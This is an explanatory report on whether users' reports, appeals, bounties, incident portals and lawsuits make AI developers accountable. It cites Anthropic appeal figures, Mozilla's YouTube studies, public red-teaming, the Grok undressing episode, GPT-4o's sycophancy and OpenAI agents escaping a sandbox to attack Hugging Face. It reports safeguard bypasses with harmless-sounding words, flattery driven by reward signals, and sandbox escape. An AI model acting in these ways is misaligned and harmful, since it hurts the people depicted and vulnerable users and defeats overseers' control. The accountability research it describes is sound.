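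University groups or consumer organisations could run such monitors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a testing service could collect its reference answers in the background, so that users get a quick result when they ask for a check. A company could try to recognise the monitor and treat it differently, but inconsistent answers elsewhere might reveal this.

Monitoring endpoints would still leave a large gap for people who use apps. The Claude faults of spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's programming interface, so a monitor there would have missed the worse results that Claude Code users were getting. Chauvin and colleagues also mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of xAI's Grok on the social network X received a version with an altered system prompt. To catch changes like these, testers would need ordinary accounts in the app, preferably many with different histories. Volunteers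 could provide the accounts, as long as they recorded every test and not just the surprising ones.

### Planting faults to measure detection

The most direct way to find out what users can detect is to plant harmless faults and see who notices. A developer and an independent auditor could agree on a secret timetable for the faults. In some weeks, the filter might refuse 1 in 50 ordinary questions about beekeeping, and in others it might fail to enforce a dummy rule against discussing an invented chemical. The weapons filter would stay on throughout.

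About half the weeks should have no planted fault, since a group that complains every week would otherwise appear to catch everything. The auditor could compare ordinary feedback, a panel that logs all its requests, an automated monitor and the developer's own staff, all without access to the timetable. Suppose there were 20 weeks with a fault and 20 without. If the panel raised an alarm in 15 of the faulty weeks and 2 of the others, its alarms would be worth investigating. If ordinary complaints rose in 9 of the faulty weeks and 9 of the others, they would not help detect faults of that size.

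Repeating the experiment with failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% would show how high the rate has to be before each group notices a fault. The panel should cover both wrongful refusals and answers that should have been blocked, because people who readily spot the first may miss the second. Its members would know that someone might be planting faults and would probably look harder than usual, so their results would be an upper limit on how well other users would do.

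As an easier first step, developers could publish weekly complaint totals, the number of requests, and the dates on which they changed a filter, model or system prompt. They may already have these records. Outsiders could then compare how often complaints rose after a change with how often they rose when nothing had changed.

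## Do reports and appeals get a result?

Complaint totals would help outsiders judge a company, but people who complain also want to know what happened to their own reports. They can report a problem to the company through a feedback button, an appeal form or a safety bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults. They can also go to a public incident database, a regulator or a court.

| Route | Who can use it | Evidence needed | Is an answer owed? | Are outcomes public? |
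|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Any user | The conversation | No | Rarely |
| Appeal form | Someone with a warning, suspension or ban | Account details and a reason | By law for some decisions in the EU; elsewhere it depends on company policy | Worldwide totals from Anthropic but not from OpenAI |
| Safety bug bounty | Often only approved testers | An attack that others can repeat | Depends on the programme's rules | Seldom |
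| AI Incident Database | Anyone | A published account of the harm | No | The incident is, but a fix may not be |
| California's incident portal | Anyone | A description, and reasons why the law covers it | No | Only in a yearly summary |
| Court | Someone with a legal claim | Proof of a breach and of harm | Yes, unless the case settles | Usually, but settlements may be secret |

### Reports to the company

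Using a feedback button takes a few seconds and can let engineers read a conversation that privacy rules would otherwise keep from them. Users don't normally get a reply.

OpenAI also takes formal reports of content that breaks the law or its rules, through ChatGPT and a web form. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI promises to review these reports "as quickly as possible" and to tell the sender about any enforcement "as appropriate". This wording sets no deadline and may not commit the company to replying. People who send plainly unfounded reports may face action themselves.

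This procedure works best against another user, such as someone who publishes a customised chatbot that helps with fraud, because OpenAI can take the chatbot down. If a mother reports that ChatGPT gave her a dangerous dose for her child's medicine, fixing the problem requires a change to the model or its filters. In its EU report for 2025, OpenAI says it closes a report without further action if the content breaks neither the law nor its terms, and a wrong dose might well break neither.

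Users can report safety issues and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) to Anthropic at usersafety@anthropic.com. That address suits the mother's complaint better, but she can't tell from the address alone whether anyone will act on what she reports.

### Did user reports change Fable 5's biology filter?

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. On 7 August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that had reduced these redirections by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. A nursing student who used to have 20 questions a month redirected would now have about 3, if her questions resembled the ones Anthropic tested. The company expected the biggest improvement in everyday health and school questions, such as how to read a lab result. Questions about virology, toxicology and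 molecular design still go to the weaker model.

The 85% covers all fallbacks, whether or not the original block was a mistake. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful requests and research that could serve good or bad ends, but it gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell how many more harmful requests, if any, now get through.

In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't credit users' complaints for any part of the change. By its account, the company knew before the release that the filter would block many harmless questions, and chose to start broad and narrow it later. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic ends the announcement by hoping that users will "continue to share" feedback, which suggests that they had sent some. In its accounts of the Claude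 Code faults, by contrast, Anthropic said that users' examples had helped.

Reports may still have influenced which topics Anthropic exempted first. The company could show this by publishing the number of complaints about each topic before August, or the number of examples from users that went into the new training data. If heavily reported topics improved more than others that the old filter had blocked just as often, that would be fairly good evidence that reports had an influence.

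### What the appeal figures can show

People who lose an account have a clearer procedure. Anthropic requires them to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. It sets no deadline for a reply, and its help page has warned of longer waits than usual after a product launch. Banned users can still export their data, though Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. The export could help them show that the company misread a conversation.

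OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces a warning, suspension or closure. It asks users to explain why the decision was wrong and to provide any account identifiers they have and details of any break-in. It sets no deadline.

About 3.3% of appeals at Anthropic succeeded in the second half of 2025, according to the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The July edition reports a share more than three times as high for the first half of 2026, so the 3.3% figure, which is sometimes cited, is out of date. Figures for the two earlier periods come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

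| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its figures and may decide an appeal in a later period than it arrived. Anthropic may also have counted different kinds of bans in different periods. In August 2025, it described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but the latest edition also mentions its terms of service and its rules on supported countries.

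A low share of reversals could mean that nearly all the bans were right, or that reviewers rarely notice a wrong one. Suppose *w* is the share of appeals that come from wrongly banned people, *s* is the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong ban, and *f* is the chance that a reviewer reverses a correct one. The share of appeals that succeed is then

*r* = *ws* + (1 − *w*)*f*

If reviewers never reverse a correct ban, *f* is zero and *r* is *w* times *s*. An *r* of 3.3% could then mean that 3.3% of the people who appealed had been wrongly banned and reviewers reversed all of those bans, or that 33% had been wrongly banned and reviewers reversed one in ten of those bans.

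The jump in the reversal rate to 10.6% is just as hard to interpret. Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more carefully, or corrected a single error that affected many accounts.

Most banned users never appeal. In the first half of 2026 there was about one appeal for every 29 bans. Many of the other users were probably spammers who opened new accounts, but some may have been people who didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble. If 10.6% of all bans had been wrong, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake, compared with the 42,000 who got them back. The true number is probably far below 1.2 million, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how far.

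An error at OpenAI suggests that reviewers can miss mistaken bans. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, a user complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug closed accounts. A reply confirmed that a "known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told anyone still affected to contact support. Another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, is about a mass suspension on 5 July 2026, which OpenAI's status updates listed as resolved. A reply acknowledged that one user's appeal might have gone through before the wider fix.

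These few people's accounts don't show how many appeals failed in this way. But a reviewer who checks only that the software flagged a user would uphold a ban caused by a fault in that software. The reviewer needs to look at what the user did.

OpenAI does not publish comparable worldwide figures. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives exact numbers for government requests and for OpenAI's reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. For the EU, where the law requires such reports, OpenAI publishes data on complaints in separate spreadsheets. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under that law, so its figures can't be used to check Anthropic's worldwide totals.

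### Evidence from social media

Neither company publishes enough to show whether one kind of appeal works better than another. Researchers have studied this more directly on social media, where people have been appealing automated decisions for longer.

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios used a large online experiment to test whether the design of an appeal affects how fairly people feel treated when a platform removes content or suspends an account. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and asked participants how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed and how much control they felt they had. None of the designs improved these ratings.

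Participants' written appeals help to explain this. Many disputed the decision, but others objected to moderation in general, to the use of software, or to rules that the platform seemed to apply inconsistently. A reviewer who can only restore or close one account can't settle those complaints. The experiment measured people's impressions, so it doesn't show whether appeals correct mistakes. An appeals process could be very good at correcting them and still leave most people dissatisfied.

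For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X to test whether reporting them would get them removed. They reported 25 as nudity shared without consent, which X's rules forbid, and the other 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but after more than three weeks it had removed none of the others.

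Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large between two groups of similar images. The most likely explanation is the law. Under American copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from lawsuits, while X faced no comparable penalty for ignoring a report under its own policy. A later American law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent.

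The study was one test of one platform, and it's easier to delete an image than to change how a model answers. A company that quickly removes everything it receives a notice about will also remove some material that should stay. Still, most reports about a chatbot's answers resemble the reports that X ignored, because they rely on the company's own policy and carry no legal deadline. The study gives users a reason to look for a procedure backed by law, even one that fits their complaint less well.

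### Bounties, flaw reports and protection for testers

People who look for faults can produce much better evidence than people who stumble on them, and companies sometimes pay them to look. Anthropic runs private bug bounties, some of which cover faults in its models, through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get GPT-5 to answer ten set questions on biology and chemistry that its safeguards should have blocked. Testers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

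These bounties are for faults that ordinary users are least likely to report, such as a way to get help with a weapon. But an ordinary user can't simply join a private programme, and if testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, the public may never learn what they found or whether the company fixed it. Bounties also tend to reward single, dramatic attacks, so reporting a filter that wrongly refuses one medical question in 50 would probably earn nothing.

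Users who test OpenAI's safeguards without an invitation risk an account warning. The page that lists OpenAI's reasons for a warning includes attempts to get around its safeguards, and it makes no exception for people who intend to report what they find.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this risk discourages useful research. It asks companies for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. It also asks for a technical safe harbour, which protects those people from losing their accounts, because the legal promise is of limited use to testers who can't access the system.

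A company could object that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for testers in advance, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Preapproval would suit academics better than ordinary users, such as a nurse who discovers a fault during a night shift, so the appeal matters more for those users.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, so that when someone finds a flaw, others can check it and act on it. The report would identify the version of the system, when the flaw occurred, how to reproduce it, which policy it breaks, and how serious and widespread it seems.

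Suppose a user finds that a homework app explains how to make a toxic gas when asked in Welsh. If the user reports only that the chatbot is dangerous, the company has very little to investigate. A flaw report with the exact question, the time and the results of ten attempts lets an engineer try to repeat the fault. The user won't know which filter was running, but the company can look that up from the time and the conversation.

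Longpre and colleagues also want companies to accept reports about a wide range of faults. They want legal protection for the people who send reports, and a way to share each report with everyone affected. The homework app's developer may have the same fault in a dozen other products, and rival models may share it, so a complaint sent only to the app would not get the fault fixed elsewhere.

Companies offer bounties and reporting addresses, but neither guarantees a standard report, a deadline or protection from a ban. A form with many technical fields could favour people who already know how to test software. Users might do better with a short form that fills in the version and time automatically, so that they only have to describe what went wrong.

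### Public incident databases

When the company doesn't respond, a user can try to make the problem public. The AI Incident Database, which began at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, holds more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, but the database relies on published accounts, so a user may first have to interest a journalist in the incident or publish their own account.

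Such a database lets a researcher connect a case in Ohio with a similar one in Spain, which the public couldn't do through either company's complaint form. But it can't make a company respond, and it is more likely to include harm that has already happened than faults that someone noticed before they caused any.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examine nine case studies of incident reporting. They list seven choices that shape a reporting system:

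- the policy goal
- who sends and who receives reports
- which kinds of incident count
- whether harm must already have happened
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether people can report anonymously
- what happens after a report

A voluntary public database and a confidential government office differ on most of these choices. The most important one for a user is whether anyone has to act on the reports, because a system can otherwise collect thousands of accurate reports without fixing anything.

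### California's reporting portal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It also lets members of the public report them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially.

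The form shouldn't be hard to fill in. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for the date, a short description, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A user may well not know the last of these.

The California act's definition of an incident excludes almost everything ordinary users would want to report. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists four kinds: unauthorised access to a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape safety controls. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), catastrophic risk means incidents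 involving 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage.

The 15-year-old whom a chatbot told to stop eating for a week would probably not qualify, even if he became ill, because bad advice isn't clearly a loss of control. A user who got real instructions for a biological weapon and reported them before anyone was hurt might not qualify either, because no catastrophe would have happened yet, even though the safeguard had failed very seriously.

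A much larger incident in the summer of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, also fell outside the law. A deputy director at the emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running when its models escaped.

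Even a report that meets the definition may go unread if it comes from a member of the public. Under the law, the office "shall review" developers' reports but "may review" the public's. That wording doesn't entitle the sender to a decision. A developer must normally report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can seek it.

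Nobody outside the state government can easily find out how often people have used the portal. Cal OES's page gives no count, and CalMatters (2025) reports that people can't use records requests to get incident reports from companies or their employees. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying" with the law. An empty portal could mean that there have been no qualifying incidents, that companies have failed to report them, or that few people know the portal exists.

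*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised totals. Under the law, these reports begin in 2027 and cover incidents the office has reviewed, so the public's reports could be missing from the totals if the office never reviews them.

The definition may also widen. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI called for a stronger law after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to cover more incidents in which companies lose control of a model. Their recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include more incident reporting and an emergency power to shut down dangerous models.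 The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) identifies how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California still has to make. For users, a duty to review and answer the public's reports would probably matter more than a longer list of incidents.

### Going to court

A lawsuit is the hardest route, but unlike a complaint form, it can force a company to hand over internal records. A user who knows only that a chatbot gave dangerous advice could learn from those records whether a classifier flagged the conversation and whether staff already knew about the fault.

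To sue, a user first needs a legal claim. SB 53 doesn't let individuals sue a company for failing to report an incident, but California's law on companion chatbots lets people sue over certain injuries. Someone whose request was wrongly refused would rarely have lost enough to justify paying a lawyer.

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. A judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Reaching a settlement took more than a year, and settlements usually end a case without a public finding on whether the company's safeguards failed.

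### What companies would need to publish

Companies could answer much of the question with data they probably already have. For each type of report (wrongful bans, wrongful refusals, missed harm and jailbreaks), they could publish how many they received, how many they answered, how long they took to answer, and whether they changed anything as a result. The figures need to be separate because a company could answer every appeal within a day and ignore every report of dangerous advice.

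Averages can hide slow replies. In its EU data, OpenAI sometimes takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those, without allowing for how many reports each contains. If 3,000 reports in one subcategory typically take an hour and 3 in another typically take 199 hours, the combined figure is 100 hours, even though nearly all the reports are in the one-hour subcategory. It would be more useful to publish the time within which the company answered half of all reports, and the time within which it answered 90%.

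Outside reviewers could test whether appeals work by re-deciding a random sample of rejected appeals without seeing the original result. If Anthropic decided every appeal it received in the first half of 2026, it rejected about 356,000. Finding 5 wrong bans in a sample of 500 would suggest about 3,600 mistakes among those rejections, while finding 150 would suggest about 107,000, more than twice the number of bans Anthropic reversed. Reviewers would also need a sample of bans that nobody appealed.

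Researchers could adapt Qiwei and colleagues' method to find out whether reports lead to fixes. They might collect 160 unrelated faults, such as harmless questions that a chatbot wrongly refuses, and divide them at random into four groups of 40. They would report one group with the feedback button, one by email and one through a formal legal complaint where the law allows it, and leave the last unreported. After two months, they would test all 160 again. They would need the unreported group because companies fix some faults anyway, as Anthropic had planned to do with its biology filter. If the company had fixed 20 of the 40 faults reported by email and 18 of the 40 unreported ones, the emails would have made little or no difference.

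## Does user participation make developers more accountable?

A company can fix every fault that users report and still not be accountable for them, because it may explain nothing, face no penalty and let the same faults return in the next release.

### What would count as an improvement

If user participation makes developers more accountable, at least one of four things should improve. Faults should come to light sooner, which researchers can measure as the number of days from when a fault starts to when someone able to fix it finds out. Companies should give reasons detailed enough for outsiders to check. They should fix their products, and the fixes should still be in place some months later. When a company breaks a rule or a promise, someone outside it should impose a consequence, such as a fine, a court order or a block on the service.

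A company can improve on one of these but not another. In May 2026, the social network X promised to review British users' reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, X's first quarterly figures met both targets. Ofcom still has concerns about how effectively X takes down illegal material, because a quick review can reach the wrong decision.

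Case histories are a poor way to measure whether user participation makes developers more accountable, because people mostly remember the campaigns that worked. Suppose users organise 100 campaigns about AI products and 10 of them lead to a change. If journalists and researchers write about 8 of the successes but only 5 of the 90 failures, the success rate in their accounts will be 62% instead of 10%.

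Even when a company makes a change that users asked for, the change usually has several possible causes. Newspapers report users' complaints, politicians respond to the coverage, and the company may react to all of them in the same week. It may also have already planned the change, as Anthropic had with its biology filter.

### Volunteers test YouTube

Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, has twice organised volunteers to study YouTube's recommendations. Each user normally sees only their own recommendations, as with a chatbot's replies.

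For the first study, published in 2021, more than 37,000 people installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting videos they regretted watching. About 1,660 of them sent 3,362 reports, 71% of which were about videos YouTube had recommended. That share means little on its own, since YouTube had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. More usefully, Mozilla found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.

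YouTube replied that it had made more than 30 changes in the previous year to reduce harmful recommendations. It had also removed about 200 of the reported videos by the time the study appeared, but it published nothing showing whether the volunteers' reports led to the removals.

The second study, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), used data from 22,722 volunteers to test whether people could stop unwanted recommendations with YouTube's controls. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* explains that the study's extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In a control group, the button did nothing.

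Mozilla then recorded what YouTube recommended. Researchers reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos, and Mozilla used a machine learning model to extend the analysis to 567,880,195 recommendations. Compared with a button that did nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

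The control group makes this much stronger evidence than a collection of complaints, because it shows how many people would have seen fewer unwanted videos whatever they pressed. Volunteers' impressions were less precise. All four controls had some effect on average, but TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that 39.3% of participants in Mozilla's survey said the controls had made no difference.

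YouTube rejected the study. infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022) quotes YouTube's reply that Mozilla had not considered "how our systems actually work". YouTube also said it did not want its controls to filter out whole topics, so some of what Mozilla counted as failure was deliberate. YouTube is not known to have changed the controls because of the study.

A regulator has since reached a similar conclusion about another company. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* said that TikTok's recommendations appeared to break the Digital Services Act. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the Commission found that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people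 watch. TikTok can still contest the finding, but if the Commission confirms it, the Commission can fine TikTok's owner up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whereas Mozilla could only publish its results and hope YouTube would act on them.

### Public red-teaming

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. In August 2023, about 2,200 people red-teamed language models from eight companies at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a false political claim. Participants didn't know whose model they were using. They held more than 17,000 conversations, and judges decided which attempts had succeeded.

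The event produced far more attempts than a small team could have made in a weekend. But the organisers' 2024 report didn't identify which company's model had failed at what. The companies received the data, but none is known to have published a list of what it fixed as a result. So readers can learn that the models had faults, but can't ask a particular company why its model still has one.

The following year's event at DEF CON came closer to holding a developer to account. It covered one named model, OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and 495 people took part. Institute staff judged the reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's public documentation. Participants could therefore get a decision from the developer, although it was judging its own work and had agreed to take part.

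In October 2024, the US standards agency NIST helped run an exercise in Virginia where a few dozen researchers tested several AI systems. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. WIRED reported in 2025 that NIST had finished a report on the exercise but not published it. In all three events, the organisers or developers controlled what the public learned.

### Grok's images of real people

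In the last days of 2025, people on X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Grok posted its pictures publicly through an account on X.

The most detailed official account comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law. On 23 and 24 December, xAI introduced a button that made it easier to edit other people's pictures. Some users got past the safeguards with harmless-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". The companies told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December. That day, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls.

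Three days later, Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

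The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Both estimates are based only on what the images showed, without checks on whether each person had consented.

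The people in the pictures and those who knew them were among the first to notice. Vicens and Satter (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos* that a musician in Rio de Janeiro posted a photo on New Year's Eve and found notifications the next day that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, learned of the images of her from a friend. The American Bazaar reports that when she asked Grok to remove one, it replied that the post was "humorous". Grok later told her it would stop making such pictures, but a statement like that doesn't change a chatbot's safeguards, and Grok continued to make them when users asked.

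Formal complaints were little more effective. X removed some of the images St. Clair reported and ruled that others broke no rules, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it could not reliably count harmful images made in Grok's separate app and website.

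Governments responded faster than usual. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an answer by 9 January. X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next few days, and Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

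The share of images showing people in "minimal attire" fell during those two weeks. The research group AI Forensics found a share of 53% in its sample from 25 December to 1 January, Computer Weekly reports, and the Canadian commissioner cites a figure of close to 10% for 13 and 14 January. Most of the fall probably came before X's second announcement and only a day or two after Ofcom opened its investigation. The cause could be the payment rule, unannounced changes to the filters, or requesters losing interest.

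Complaints probably mattered mainly because they were public. The Canadian commissioner opened the case after press reports, without waiting for an individual complaint, and Ofcom also cited widespread reports. The companies knew about the problem 11 days before they imposed the first limit, so a faster way for users to report it would have made little difference. Similar cases had surfaced in May 2025 without leading to a lasting fix.

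The January limits covered Grok's public account but not its app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. In June, journalists asked about sexualised pictures of famous women on Grok's website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the companies did not answer but removed the material soon afterwards. By October, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had stopped people in Britain from using the app to make pornographic content, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

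Legal consequences have been slower. In June, the Canadian commissioner found that the companies had broken privacy law and had still not shown that their new safeguards worked. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that xAI agreed to look for problems instead of waiting for complaints, but the commissioner has no power to fine it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, lists the British case as open, with no finding on Grok.

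The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act had assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent took effect in December. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* traces the ban to the outrage over Grok. The ban may be the complaints' most lasting result, though it doesn't apply retroactively to xAI's conduct in January.

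In its investigation in Britain, Ofcom also found a fault that public complaints had not identified. Under certain conditions, accounts without an age check could still see pornography on X that was supposed to be restricted to adults. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. But the public has learned little about what X told the regulator. When someone made a freedom-of-information request about X's answers, Ofcom cited an absolute exemption, which meant it did not have to weigh the public interest in releasing them.

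### When users want the wrong thing

The people who asked Grok for these pictures were also users, and they participated enthusiastically. On 6 January, X's head of product said the network had just recorded its highest engagement ever, although he didn't mention the images. A company that judges a feature by how much people use it would have considered those days a success.

OpenAI had already shown how users' approval can weaken a safeguard. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

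OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on users' ratings, the scores are

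honest = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

When *w* is 20%, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply takes the lead once *w* passes one third, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

Users' opinions misled OpenAI a second time before the release. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI went with the users and later said this was "the wrong call". The company had no test for flattery that could have settled the disagreement.

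After the release, users complained that the model was sycophantic, and OpenAI was monitoring these complaints among other signals. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Users therefore helped to cause the fault and to reveal it. People who press a button after one reply are judging whether they liked that reply, but those who complained had noticed a pattern over several days.

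OpenAI gave unusually detailed reasons and promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. Its explanation of the cause is its own early assessment, and the update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations. Still, the case is strong evidence that more feedback doesn't necessarily make a product safer.

In August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after users complained about losing it. The company had removed its older models without warning when it launched GPT-5 on a Thursday. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a flood of complaints, including a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to restore the model. He admitted that suddenly removing models people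 depended on had been a mistake, and said ChatGPT would start to show which model was answering.

The protest seems to have succeeded by the four measures, since OpenAI gave a reason, changed the product within days and faced a credible threat of losing subscribers. But OpenAI had described GPT-5 as less prone to flattery, so some users were asking for a more flattering model back. Others had lost a tool they used for work, and suddenly removing a chatbot can hurt someone who relies on it for support. The protest shows that OpenAI responds to customer pressure, which can favour either stronger or weaker safeguards.

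### Who takes part and who does the work

The users who protested about GPT-4o could see what they had lost and could threaten to cancel. Many of the people harmed by Grok could not see what someone else was doing with their photographs, and might not have had an xAI account to cancel. A feedback button inside Grok would not have helped the three teenagers from Tennessee who sued xAI in March, saying that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into sexual images without their knowledge.

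Organised projects also hear from a narrow group. Mozilla's volunteers had to install a browser extension, and only about 4% of those in the first study sent a report. People at a hackers' conference are likely to be good at breaking software but less likely to know how a frightened teenager talks to a chatbot. Counting complaints also gives the most weight to large groups with spare time, even if a small group suffers much worse harm.

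Fame did not guarantee a response either. St. Clair had a large audience and a personal connection to X's owner, but she said her complaints to X's staff "went nowhere", according to The News Minute. Less prominent people may not complain at all. In 2022, Bogdana Rakova, a fellow at Mozilla, asked OpenAI's image generator for a picture about environmental degradation and received a notice that the request might break the rules. She could only write to a general support address, which she compared to a black hole and was reluctant to use.

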